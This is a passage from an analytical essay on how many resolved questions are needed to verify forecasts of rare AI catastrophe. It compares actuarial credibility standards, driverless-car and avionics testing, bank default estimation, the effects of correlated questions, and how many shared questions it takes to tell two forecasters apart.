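Even 1,200 questions are usually too few, because the interval is built around the observed rate, which can differ from the rate the forecaster stated. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the whole interval falls between 0.5% and 2% only when 12, 13 or 14 events occur. That happens 31% of the time, so most accurate forecasters would fail to prove their accuracy. With about 2,500 questions and 25 expected events, their chance of success rises to 80%. At a rate of 0.1%, the same chance requires about 25,000 questions.

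### How other fields set the number

Actuaries face this problem when an insurer has too few claims of its own to set a premium. They call an observed claim rate fully credible when it is very likely to be close to the true rate. The usual standard is a 90% probability of being within 5% of the true rate, according to Atkinson (2019) in *Credibility Methods Applied to Life, Health, and Pensions*. In a normal distribution, 90% of outcomes fall within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean. With *N* expected claims the standard deviation is √*N*, so the standard requires 1.645√*N* = 0.05*N*, which gives *N* = 1,082. Jones, Bowers and Mayerson give nearly the same number, 1,084, as the general standard in automobile liability insurance. In an example from Predictive Analytics & Futurism (2017), a newsletter for actuaries, 1,082 of 100,000 policyholders die, a rate of about 1%. A forecaster who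 says 1% would similarly need a record of roughly 108,000 questions to be fully credible in this sense.

Actuaries still use smaller records, but give them less weight. Under the common square-root rule, the observed rate from *N* events gets a weight of √(*N*/1,082), and the rest goes to a prior rate such as an industry average. With twelve events, that weight is 10.5%. If the prior rate is 1% and a record of 400 questions contains 12 events, an observed rate of 3%, the weighted rate is only 1.21%. US pension rules are stricter, and a plan with fewer than 100 deaths must use the official mortality table without adjustment.

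This works because insurers have a reliable prior rate to fall back on. Atkinson points out that the square-root rule treats the prior rate as fully credible, which can give it more weight than it deserves. Life insurers at least have mortality tables built from very large numbers of deaths. For AI catastrophe, the prior rate would have to be someone else's forecast, with no better track record.

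Test driving is closer to AI catastrophe, since the event that matters most is also the rarest. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the formula behind the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than that takes 275 million miles without a death. 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the rate to within 20% with the same confidence takes (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, which at the 2013 rate means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving for the same 100 cars. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so estimating their rate to the same precision takes only 125 million miles.

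*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises the RAND model and similar ones for relying on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This problem hardly affects the estimate based on 96 deaths, and it doesn't apply to the 275-million-mile figure, which comes from the exact binomial formula. It would matter for an estimate based on a dozen events, and Kalra and Paddock themselves suggest exact intervals when there are fewer than 30.

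Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has now almost covered the first of these distances, with 271.3 million miles reported without a human driver through June 2026. The most severe category in its comparison with human drivers is crashes that cause serious injury or death, and it reports 95% fewer of these than it would expect from human drivers on the same roads. That result is statistically significant because such crashes are common enough and the difference is large enough, but a comparison of deaths alone would still rest on only about three expected deaths at RAND's benchmark rate. The cars were also carrying passengers while they accumulated these miles, so much of the evidence came too late to inform the decision to carry them.

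The required probability of failure is even lower for aircraft software. The most often quoted requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that this is less extravagant than it sounds, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. But no test could practically run long enough to confirm that software meets it. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for over a million years, on average, before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running at once would take 114 years.

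One failure would not be enough anyway. According to Butler and Finelli, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate misses about half of the systems that are ten times worse than required if it stops at the first failure, and about 2% if it stops at the third. By their formula, a test needs 15 failures to have an 80% chance of detecting a system that fails twice as often as required, which is close to the dozen events found above by a different method.

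Calendar time matters in these tests only because it limits the number of trials. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month in service, and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, it would need only 16 days of testing to meet the same standard. Tests of forecasting can't be sped up this way, because even if an AI system answers thousands of questions about the future in an afternoon, nobody can score the answers until the questions resolve.

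Littlewood and Strigini show that, for an observer with no useful prior knowledge, a program that has run for *t* hours without failing has an even chance of running for another *t*. Such an observer would have to watch a program run for a billion hours without failing to believe that it will probably last another billion. Reaching that belief with much less testing requires a strong prior belief that the program is reliable. For example, an observer who concludes after 1,000 hours without a failure that the program has an even chance of lasting a million hours must have given that outcome nearly a 46% chance before the test. Short forecasting records have the same weakness. Fifty questions without an event are only 1.6 times as likely if the event rate is 0.01% as if it is 1%, so anyone convinced of the lower rate after seeing such a record must have been mostly convinced of it beforehand.

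When programmers fix a fault, they may also introduce another, so earlier testing is weaker evidence about the new version. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to regain high confidence except by running the new version for a long time. The same doubt applies to the earlier record of an AI forecasting model that its developer retrains after a bad miss. A good record for the method that produced the model adds only a little confidence. If a method has succeeded ten times out of ten and the observer started with a uniform prior on its success rate, the chance that it succeeds again is 11/12, or about 92%.

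Regulators have responded by not relying on failure rates that nobody can verify. Littlewood and Strigini cite British guidelines for nuclear plants under which safety assessors never assume that critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, whatever its makers believe. By the rule of three, establishing even that rate would take 30,000 demands without a failure.

Banks face a similar problem with loans to governments, other banks and other safe borrowers, which can go years without a default. Pluto and Tasche (2005), in *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, propose using the upper confidence limit as the estimate, since regulators want banks to be cautious. In their example, none of 800 borrowers has defaulted, with 100 in the safest grade, 400 in the middle and 300 in the riskiest. The estimate for the riskiest grade relies only on its own 300 borrowers,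 so the 95% upper limit on its default rate is 0.99%. The estimate for the safest grade can use all 800, because its default rate can be no higher than that of the other two, and its limit is 0.37%. If three borrowers default in the two riskier grades and none in the safest, the limit for the safest grade still rises to 0.97%.

A forecaster's questions can be pooled in the same way. If 300 questions at 1% and 500 questions at lower probabilities all resolve without an event, all 800 count as evidence about the event rate in the lower group. But Pluto and Tasche assume that the bank has ranked its borrowers correctly. The corresponding assumption here is that the forecaster can distinguish between very small probabilities, which is itself hard to demonstrate.

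The 95% level is also only a convention. For the 300 riskiest borrowers, the limit is 0.23% at 50% confidence and 2.28% at 99.9%. Pluto and Tasche think levels below 95% suit their purpose better, and Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% for vehicle components. At 50% confidence, 69 questions without an event would support a 1% ceiling, while 99% confidence would require 459. Assuming independence can matter just as much, since a moderate correlation between borrowers raises the 95% limit for the same 300 from 0.99% to 2.78%.

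| Standard | Events needed | Questions at a rate of 1% | Questions at a rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% ceiling (rule of three, Pluto and Tasche) | 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| Within a factor of two, 95% confidence | 12 | 1,200 | 12,000 |
| Within 20%, 95% confidence (Kalra and Paddock) | 96 | 9,600 | 96,000 |
| Minimum for any weight under US pension rules (Atkinson) | 100 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Within 5%, 90% confidence (Atkinson) | 1,082 | 108,200 | 1,082,000 |

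The strictest of these standards requires about 360 times as many questions as the most lenient. An insurer whose premiums are 5% too low may lose its profit, so it has good reason to want 1,082 claims. Forecasts of AI catastrophe don't need that precision, because the ones in dispute differ by factors of eight or more. Accuracy within a factor of two would be enough to settle most of that dispute, but no forecaster who has to collect the questions one year at a time could achieve even that.

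### What five years without a catastrophe would show

The Delphi panel's forecasts cover late 2025 to late 2030. Suppose that the 18 of its 24 domains rated at 10% or more each had exactly a 10% chance of catastrophe, and that the domains were independent. The chance of no catastrophe in any of the 18 would be 0.9¹⁸, or 15%, so five years without one would not be enough to reject the panel's forecasts as exaggerated at the usual 5% level. Rejecting them would take at least 29 such domains, all without a catastrophe.

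Using more of the published numbers changes the result only slightly. Saeri and colleagues list probabilities between 12.8% and 21.5% for the five most severe risks. With those figures, and 10% for each of 13 other domains, the chance of no catastrophe is 9%. Adding the remaining six domains at 5% each lowers it to 7%.

The test could also show, at the 5% level, that the panel had been too optimistic, but only if at least five of the 18 domains produced a catastrophe within the five years. If every domain really carried a 10% risk, four or more would produce a catastrophe 9.8% of the time, and five or more 2.8% of the time.

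Five years without a catastrophe would still be evidence for a lower probability. If the true probability were 1% in each domain, all 18 would stay free of catastrophe 83% of the time. That outcome is 5.6 times as likely if the probability is 1% as it is if the probability is 10%, so someone who initially found the two equally plausible should then give the 1% figure a probability of about 85%. But the record could not show that the true probability is at most 1%. The exact 95% upper limit after 18 questions without an event is 15%, which is higher than the 10% forecast being tested.

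The calculation also depends on the panel's assumption that no new safeguards are introduced. When the panel instead assumed practical and cost-effective safeguards, its estimate for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%, and its estimate for competition between developers fell from 16.6% to 7%. If such safeguards are introduced before 2030, a period without catastrophes will be weak evidence of whether the original estimates were accurate.

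Independence is the weakest assumption. Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not assess the chance of at least one catastrophe across the domains, and that the outcomes are probably correlated. In the extreme case, if a single cause produced either all 18 catastrophes or none, the chance of five years without one would be 90% instead of 15%. Some domains also overlap by definition. An attack with a biological weapon that an AI system helped make could count both under weapons and cyberattacks and under dangerous capabilities.

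## Why related questions count for less than their number

Five years without a catastrophe in the Delphi panel's 18 domains would count for much more if the domains were fully independent than if they all depended on a single cause. Most sets of AI questions fall between these extremes because the questions share some of their causes.

One shared cause is the pace of progress. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that AI capabilities tend to improve together, so a model that is useful for writing malware is probably also useful for evading detection. Most current risk models treat such factors as independent, and modelling the links is laborious because even ten factors form 45 pairs. Another cause is the small number of developers. If many companies build their products on the same few models, a flaw in one model can cause incidents in several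 industries at once. Regulation can also be a shared cause. The EU's AI Act places duties on every provider of the most advanced general-purpose models, and if those duties reduce risk, they lower the chance of many of the forecast events in the same year.

### The effective number of questions

Suppose that *n* questions each have probability *p*, and that any two outcomes have a correlation of ρ. If ρ is zero, the number of events has a variance of *np*(1 − *p*). Otherwise, each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs adds ρ*p*(1 − *p*), which multiplies the variance by 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ. The observed frequency is then only as precise as it would be with a smaller number of independent questions. That smaller number is the effective number of questions:

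effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

As *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it.

For rare events, even a correlation that looks negligible can keep the effective number of questions low. If two events each have probability *p* and their correlation is ρ, the chance of one once the other has happened is *p* + ρ(1 − *p*). With *p* = 1% and ρ = 0.02, that is 2.98%, so one event makes the other about three times as likely. An increase of that size would not be surprising for two questions about products built on the same AI model, yet a correlation of 0.02 limits the effective number to 50. Three hundred such questions count as about 43 independent ones, and a thousand count as about 48.

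The same limit can be expressed in events. If one event makes another *k* times as likely, ρ is about (*k* − 1)*p*, so the effective number of questions cannot exceed roughly 1/((*k* − 1)*p*). That many independent questions would produce 1/(*k* − 1) events on average, whether *p* is 1% or 0.01%. If *k* is 3, even an endless record estimates the rate no better than an independent record with half an expected event. Estimating the rate to within a factor of two takes about a dozen events, so *k* would have to be below about 1.08. It would probably be very hard to show that AI questions are so nearly independent.

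### Many forecasts of one event

AI systems can produce any number of forecasts without adding outcomes to the record. If a thousand systems each forecast the same event, or one system revises its forecast daily for three years, the record gains about a thousand forecasts but only one outcome. Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events*, explain that separate events that always turn out alike are no more useful than a single event for finding out who forecasts well. If *m* events fall into unrelated blocks of *b* events that turn out alike, they are worth *m*/*b* independent events.

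A benchmark can therefore contain many more forecasts than events. When it was introduced, *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested AI forecasters on 1,000 questions every two weeks. Half of these combined two of the other questions and asked for the probability of each of the four joint results, such as both events happening or only the first. Some questions came from datasets, such as monthly counts of protests in a country, and the systems had to answer these for eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead. Two such questions and their combination required 48 forecasts but had only 16 outcomes, all from two data series. The 32 joint forecasts added no outcomes, though they did test whether a forecaster knew which events tend to occur together.

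The formula for the effective number also applies to several forecasters answering the same questions. For *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, 568 resolved Metaculus questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, or 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. At 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and no number of similar models could be worth more than 1.3. Spiro gives a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, which would put their limit between about 3 and 10.

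However, these correlations reflect more than shared bias. Spiro defines an error as the stated probability minus the outcome, which is the same for all three models. Suppose two forecasters predict fair coin flips, with probabilities that scatter independently around 50% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.96, although they share no bias. Averaging more forecasters can cancel out the independent scatter, but not the uncertainty about the outcome.

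### A record without events

The effective number describes the precision of an observed frequency, but finding the chance that a record contains no events requires a fuller model of how the questions depend on one another. In the beta-binomial model, all the questions share one hidden rate, and their outcomes are independent once that rate is fixed. The hidden rate follows a beta distribution with parameters *a* = *p*(1/ρ − 1) and *b* = (1 − *p*)(1/ρ − 1). With *p* = 1% and ρ = 0.02, *a* is 0.49 and *b* is 48.51.

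The chance that *n* questions all resolve without an event is a product of *n* fractions:

*b*/(*a* + *b*) × (*b* + 1)/(*a* + *b* + 1) × … × (*b* + *n* − 1)/(*a* + *b* + *n* − 1)

The first fraction is 48.51/49, or 99%. The second is 49.51/50, or 99.02%, because one question without an event is slight evidence that the hidden rate is low. For 300 questions, the product, which is the chance that none has an event, is 38.0%, compared with 4.9% if the questions were independent. A 1% ceiling therefore requires about 21,800 questions, rather than the 299 given by the rule of three.

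| Correlation ρ | Chance of another event after one | Limit on the effective number | Chance of no event in 300 questions | Event-free questions needed for a 1% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | none | 4.9% | 299 |
| 0.001 | 1.1% | 1,000 | 7.2% | about 350 |
| 0.005 | 1.5% | 200 | 15.9% | about 690 |
| 0.01 | 2.0% | 100 | 25.0% | about 1,920 |
| 0.02 | 3.0% | 50 | 38.0% | about 21,800 |
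| 0.05 | 6.0% | 20 | 58.2% | about 130 million |

The last column rises so steeply because a long event-free record has two possible explanations. The average rate may be below 1%, or it may be 1% and the hidden rate happened to be very low this time. Adding questions that share the same hidden rate does little to show which explanation is right.

The LEAP experts' forecasts for 2030, 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress, suggest how such a correlation could arise. In a simplified example, a large set of questions has these same probabilities, and progress will be either slow or rapid. A 24% chance of rapid progress gives the experts' overall forecast of 0.3%. The correlation between outcomes is then 0.005, which limits the effective number of questions to about 194. If the questions were independent, 998 without an event would support a ceiling of 0.3%. In the example, a record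 of that length would have a 34% chance of containing no events even if the average rate were exactly 0.3%, and supporting the same ceiling would take about 3,400 questions without an event.

In this example, nearly all the event-free records come from slow progress, while 80% of the average risk comes from rapid progress. An event-free record would be good evidence that conditions had been safe so far. In the beta-binomial example, 300 questions without an event lower the chance of an event on the next question from 1% to 0.14% if the hidden rate stays the same. Someone who thinks a catastrophe would come only after conditions change can accept that evidence and still believe the original 1%.

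### Testing for clusters

In a bank backtest, a model that ignores changes in volatility can produce the right number of exceptions over several years, even though most of them fall in a few turbulent weeks. In *Evaluating interval forecasts* (1998), Christoffersen criticised earlier work for testing only the overall frequency of exceptions and developed a framework that also tests whether they are independent.

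His independence test compares the chance of an exception on the day after an exception with the chance on the day after an ordinary day. Let *n*₀₁ be the number of ordinary days followed by an exception, *n*₁₁ the number of exceptions followed by another, and *n*₀₀ and *n*₁₀ the corresponding numbers followed by an ordinary day. The two observed frequencies are π₀ = *n*₀₁/(*n*₀₀ + *n*₀₁) and π₁ = *n*₁₁/(*n*₁₀ + *n*₁₁), and π is the frequency for both kinds of day together. The test statistic is

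*LR* = 2 [ *n*₀₁ ln π₀ + *n*₀₀ ln(1 − π₀) + *n*₁₁ ln π₁ + *n*₁₀ ln(1 − π₁) − (*n*₀₁ + *n*₁₁) ln π − (*n*₀₀ + *n*₁₀) ln(1 − π) ]

The cut-off is 3.84, as in Kupiec's test.

A bank's model with five exceptions in 250 days passes Kupiec's test whenever they occur. If all five fall on consecutive days in the middle of the year, Christoffersen's statistic is 31.0 and the model fails. If only two are consecutive, the statistic is 3.2 and the model passes. If the five fall on alternate days, the statistic is 0.2, even though they all lie within nine days, because the test compares each day only with the one before it. Pajhede (2017), in *Backtesting Value-at-Risk*, notes that Christoffersen's tests have low power on simulated data that resemble real returns, and extends them to detect dependence over longer gaps.

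The same test applies to a forecaster's questions, taken in the order they resolve. But if no events have occurred, π₁ is zero divided by zero, and the test cannot show whether the questions were independent. Event-free records are the ones people would most like to use as evidence of low risk, and for these the case for independence has to come from knowledge of what causes the events.

### The one-factor model of loan defaults

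When lenders cannot test for dependence, they can put an assumed amount of it into the calculation. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, in *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005), describes the model behind its capital rules for loans, which Oldrich Vasicek developed from earlier work by Robert Merton. Each borrower's assets change in value for two reasons, the state of the economy, which affects everyone, and the borrower's own luck. In symbols, the change for borrower *i* is

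*V*ᵢ = √*r* *S* + √(1 − *r*) *e*ᵢ

where *S* is the common factor, *e*ᵢ is the borrower's own luck, and all these variables have a standard normal distribution. The borrower defaults if *V*ᵢ falls below a threshold, chosen so that this happens with probability *p*. Here *r* is the correlation between two borrowers' asset values, which is much larger than the correlation ρ between their defaults.

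The Committee set *r* for large companies using default data from the supervisors of major economies. The value of *r* ranges from 12% for the riskiest borrowers to 24% for the safest, and is 19% for loans with a 1% default probability. For those loans, the correlation between defaults is 0.023, close to the 0.02 used above. Their default probability is 0.48% in a median year and 14% in the worst year in a thousand, so a lender who judges them by one typical year will underestimate their average default rate by about half. No one has comparable data on AI catastrophes, so applying this correlation to them is only an illustration.

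Pluto and Tasche used the model, with *r* at 12%, to obtain the 2.78% ceiling for 300 borrowers without a default. Correlation raises the ceiling much more at high confidence levels, because it makes both very quiet and very bad years more common. At 50% confidence, the ceiling rises only from 0.23% to 0.37%, but at 99.9% it rises from 2.28% to 9.84%.

The number of questions needed also depends on the choice of model. If *r* is set at 17.6%, the one-factor model has the same average rate of 1% and the same ρ of 0.02 as the beta-binomial example. The chance of no event in 300 questions is similar in the two models, at 31% and 38% respectively, but a 1% ceiling requires only about 2,300 questions under the one-factor model, compared with 21,800 under the beta-binomial. The beta-binomial requires more because it gives an 8% chance that the hidden rate is below 0.01%, compared with 0.6% in the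 one-factor model, and rates that low can keep even a very long record free of events. Any required number of correlated questions therefore depends on an assumption about how often conditions are exceptionally safe, which is very hard to check.

### Spreading the questions out

Forecasters can raise the effective number of questions by covering unrelated mechanisms in different countries, such as errors by medical software in Japan, voice-cloning fraud in Brazil and accidents with warehouse robots in Germany. Suppose 600 questions fall into 60 groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group and none between groups. The correlation within groups multiplies the variance by 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the effective number is about 316. If all 600 questions had that correlation with one another, the effective number would be only about 10.

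But a correlation of only 0.005 between the groups takes away much of the gain. The variance grows by another 590 × 0.005 = 2.95, the effective number falls to 124, and adding more groups can never raise it above 200. Frongillo and colleagues illustrate the two levels with American elections. A local ballot measure may affect neighbouring districts in New York but not Los Angeles, while a presidential candidate affects both places. Spreading questions across states therefore reduces the influence of the ballot measure but not of the candidate. The general pace of AI progress could similarly influence all AI questions, and asking about a new country or mechanism will not remove that influence if the same models are in use.

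Paleka and colleagues recommend testing AI forecasters on several separate periods, because one election or pandemic can affect most of the questions about a given period, and writing more questions about that period doesn't fix this. They add that the tests must differ in when the forecasts are made as well as in when the outcomes occur, so that the result of any one election is unknown in only one test.

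The benefit can be large in the loan model. When Pluto and Tasche follow the same 300 borrowers for five years without a default, the 95% ceiling on the yearly default rate falls from 2.78% to 0.37%, a factor of 7.5. Five times as many independent loans would lower it only by a factor of five. The extra gain comes from seeing the loans in several economic climates, so it depends on the climate changing. Their example assumes a correlation of 0.3 between successive years in the common factor, which makes years four apart almost unrelated. They call this choice partly a matter of taste.

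AI progress may be much more persistent than that. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) gives a standard formula for observations correlated over time, in which *k* periods are worth

*k* / [ 1 + 2 Σ ρ(*h*)(1 − *h*/*k*) ]

where ρ(*h*) is the correlation between periods *h* apart and the sum runs from *h* = 1 to *k* − 1. If the correlation is 0.3 between successive years and shrinks by the same factor with each further year, ten years are worth 5.8 independent ones for estimating the average of the common factor. If it is 0.9, they are worth only 1.4.

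A better argument for independence is that forecasters can adjust to a shared cause once they see it. If progress has already become rapid when the forecaster answers, the higher risk can go into every stated probability, and only the remaining surprises will be correlated. This works best for questions that resolve soon, because less can change in the meantime. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) compares 61 weather forecasts made six days apart. The correlation between successive errors is below 0.01 for forecasts up to 15 days ahead and 0.08 for forecasts 35 days ahead. Even at 0.08, the 61 forecasts count as about 52 independent ones. Forecasts of AI catastrophe look years or decades ahead, so an unforeseen change has far more time to affect them all.

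### Outcomes that lose relevance

Collecting questions over many years helps less when the world changes in the meantime. Jackson and colleagues note that methods of cyberattack and defence change from month to month, so a model of one typical attack may not describe even a single year. AI systems could do much less in 2022, so an outcome from that year may be of little use in judging how well someone can forecast the risks of today's systems.

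A simple way to allow for this is to let each outcome lose half its weight every two years. The weight after *t* years is 2^(−*t*/2), and a forecaster who resolves *m* questions a year will approach a total weight of

*m* × 2/ln 2 ≈ 2.9*m*

At 50 questions a year, a forecaster's record levels off at the equivalent of 144 current questions. In the earlier calculation, the forecaster's ceiling reached 1% after six years without an event, but when older outcomes count for less, it never falls below about 2%. Maintaining a 1% ceiling would take about 104 independent questions a year, and a 0.1% ceiling about 1,040. If outcomes lose half their weight every year instead, both of these yearly totals double.

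The two-year half-life is an assumption, and different uses of the record may need different half-lives. A failure rate for one generation of AI systems could become irrelevant within months, while evidence that a forecaster responds sensibly to new information could stay relevant much longer. Ageing also reduces the benefit of spreading questions over time. With a correlation of 0.02, the 144 questions would count for only about 37 independent ones. Waiting for different conditions could reduce that correlation, but after ten years an outcome keeps only 3% of its original weight.

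## How many shared questions separate two forecasters

A decision-maker with two conflicting forecasts may only want to know which forecaster to believe. If both have answered the same questions, finding out can take fewer questions than testing either one alone, because luck with the outcomes affects both scores. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, put the number of forecasts needed as high as a trillion. That figure comes from a purely statistical thought experiment, separate from the essay's policy argument and its doubts that skill carries over between dissimilar events.

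### The thought experiment

Narayanan and Kapoor compare two hypothetical forecasters, F and G, who answer questions whose true probabilities range evenly from 0 to 100%. F knows every true probability and states it. G knows them too but never goes below 1%, so G says 1% for an event whose true probability is 0.2%. For F to have a 95% chance of the better score, each must make on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the log score, or a trillion under the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a systematic overestimate of such low-probability risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

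A footnote gives the derivation. Let ε be G's floor, here 0.01. The two forecasters differ only on questions with a true probability below ε, which make up a share ε of all questions. On those questions, F's expected advantage is ε/4, or 0.0025, under the log score and ε²/3, or 0.000033, under the Brier score. Averaging over all questions multiplies these advantages by ε, giving 0.000025 and 0.00000033.

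Luck affects the scores far more than F's advantage does. The variance of a single score is about 0.1 (see footnote), so the gap between the two forecasters' average scores over *N* questions has a standard deviation of about √(0.1/*N*). For F's advantage to stand out from this noise, *N* has to grow as 1/ε⁴ under the log score and 1/ε⁶ under the Brier score, which gives 10⁸ and 10¹² questions when ε is 0.01.

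These figures are orders of magnitude. With the exact variances, 0.25 for the log score and 0.039 for the Brier score, a 95% chance of separating F from G takes about 2.1 billion forecasts from each forecaster under the log score and 1.9 trillion under the Brier score. The derivation is therefore sound, and if anything it understates the number needed under the log score. But it rests on two assumptions that a tester could avoid. First, F and G forecast "two different sets of events", so one may get easier questions or luckier outcomes. Second, only 1% of the questions are about events with a probability below 1%, so the other 99% add noise without showing any difference between F and G.

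### The same comparison on shared questions

If F and G answer the same questions, their scores are identical wherever the true probability is 1% or more, and those questions drop out when one score is subtracted from the other. For F to have a 95% chance of finishing ahead, the number of questions must be about

*N* = 1.645² × (variance of the score difference) / (mean score difference)²

Under the log score, the mean and variance of the score difference are both about ε²/4 per question, so *N* is about 10.8/ε², or 108,000 when ε = 0.01. Under the Brier score, the mean is ε³/3 and the variance is about ε⁴/3, so *N* is 8.1/ε², or 81,000 for the same ε. If the tester also keeps only questions with a true probability below 1%, both values of *N* fall by another factor of 100.

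| Questions | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, all probabilities | 2.1 billion | 1.9 trillion |
| Different questions, all below 1% | 101,000 | 23 million |
| Same questions, all probabilities | 108,000 | 81,000 |
| Same questions, all below 1% | 1,080 | 810 |

The Brier score barely changes with errors at low probabilities, which is why it does so badly in the first two rows. On shared questions, it does slightly better than the log score because the noise in the difference between the forecasters' scores shrinks along with the difference.

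When two forecasters' scores are equally variable and have a correlation of ρ, scoring both on the same questions multiplies the number of questions required by 1 − ρ. The log scores of F and G have a correlation of about 0.99995. Software for planning such comparisons often assumes separate samples. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examines five power-analysis tools for comparing AI models on the same prompts. With three of them, a user who multiplies the number given for each group by 1 − ρ gets only half the questions needed.

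The normal approximation is unreliable for the last row of the table, because 1,080 questions with an average probability of 0.5% produce only 5.4 events on average. Under the log score, F gains about 0.005 on each question without an event, or 5.4 in total. On each event F loses ln(0.01/*p*), which averages 0.5 but can be much larger if *p* was tiny. Calculating the distribution of these losses, with the number of events treated as a Poisson variable, gives F about a 93% chance of finishing ahead. The chance is about the same with 810 questions under the Brier score. Reaching 95% takes about 1,350 questions under the log score and 1,000 under the Brier score. These numbers are about a quarter higher than the approximation gave, a small difference compared with the reduction from billions.

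Narayanan and Kapoor are still right about general question sets, except very large ones. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis of ForecastBench, found that no AI system on that benchmark had answered more than 3,076 resolved market questions, about a thirty-fifth of the 108,000 needed under the log score. Real question sets contain more extreme probabilities than the thought experiment. Dominus found that half of the benchmark's market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, compared with a tenth under an even spread. If those prices were right and spread evenly within the two bands, 5% of the questions would have probabilities below 1%, and separating F from G under the log score would take about 22,000 shared questions, still about seven times the benchmark's largest record on market questions.

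Lower probabilities require more questions. If G's floor were 0.1%, separating the two forecasters would take about 10,800 questions under the log score, even if all of them had probabilities below 0.1%. Narayanan and Kapoor consider one forecaster who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% and another who puts it at one in a million, and they write that no scoring rule adequately penalizes such an overestimate. If one in a million is right for the shared questions, about 300 of them are enough to reject the 1% forecast by the rule of three. Rejecting a forecast of 0.01% would take 30,000, so in practice hardly anyone could show that it was exaggerated.

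### How much evidence each question provides

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a record favours one forecaster over another. It applies to any two forecasters, whereas F and G are an unusual pair because one of them knows every true probability. If the first forecaster gives an event probability *p* and the second gives it *q*, the odds in favour of the first are multiplied by *p*/*q* if the event happens and by (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*) if it doesn't. When the questions are independent, the ratio for the whole record is the product of these factors, and its logarithm is the difference between the forecasters' total log scores. A ratio of 20 to 1 takes someone from even odds to about 95% confidence in the favoured forecaster.

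If *p* is the true probability, each question adds on average

*D* = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

to the logarithm of the ratio. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, explains it through betting, as the average growth rate in the logarithm of a gambler's money when the gambler knows the true probability and bets optimally against a bookmaker who doesn't. The number of questions at which the expected evidence reaches 20 to 1 is ln 20 divided by *D*.

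If one forecaster says 1% and the other says 0.1%, the number of questions needed to separate them depends on who is right. If 1% is right, the first term of *D* is 0.01 × ln 10 = 0.0230 and the second is 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) = −0.0090, so *D* is 0.0141 and separating them takes 2.996/0.0141, or about 213 questions. If 0.1% is right, *D* is 0.0067 and it takes 445.

| Forecasts | Correct one | Questions for expected evidence of 20 to 1 | Questions for an 80% chance of 20 to 1 | Non-events that cancel one event |
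|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.1% | 1% | 213 | 427 | 254 |
| 1% and 0.1% | 0.1% | 445 | 587 | 254 |
| 3% and 0.38% | 3% | 83 | 183 | 78 |
| 3% and 0.38% | 0.38% | 160 | 191 | 78 |

The bottom two rows use the AI experts' and superforecasters' median XPT forecasts for extinction by 2100. If the two groups disagreed as widely on other, independent questions, the outcomes of fewer than 200 of them would probably show which group was right about those questions.

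The last column shows how uneven the evidence is. When the forecasts are 1% and 0.1%, a single event multiplies the odds in favour of the higher forecast by ten. A question without an event multiplies the odds in favour of the lower forecast by only 1.009. It takes about 254 such questions to cancel one event, so a single event can erase a lead that the 0.1% forecaster built up over years.

For this reason, expected evidence is a poor guide to what a particular record will contain. After 213 questions with a true rate of 1%, the ratio reaches 20 to 1 only if at least three events have happened, which has a 36% chance. There is a 12% chance of no events, in which case the ratio favours the wrong forecaster by about 7 to 1. An 80% chance of reaching 20 to 1 requires twice as many questions. The ratio can favour the wrong forecaster for a while, but it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching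 20 to 1 against a forecaster who is right. The same limit applies to the critic's money in the e-value test.

Narayanan and Kapoor also say that scores are insensitive to overestimates but extremely sensitive to underestimates. They have in mind a forecaster who says 0% and receives an infinite penalty under the log score when the event occurs. The asymmetry is modest between forecasts of 1% and 0.1%. Based on the expected evidence from each question, showing that 1% is too high takes about twice as many questions as showing that 0.1% is too low.

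### When neither forecaster is right

Likelihood ratios give small counts of shared questions partly because the calculation assumes that one of the two forecasters has the correct probability. A more cautious tester asks only which forecast is closer to the true probability, without assuming that either is correct.

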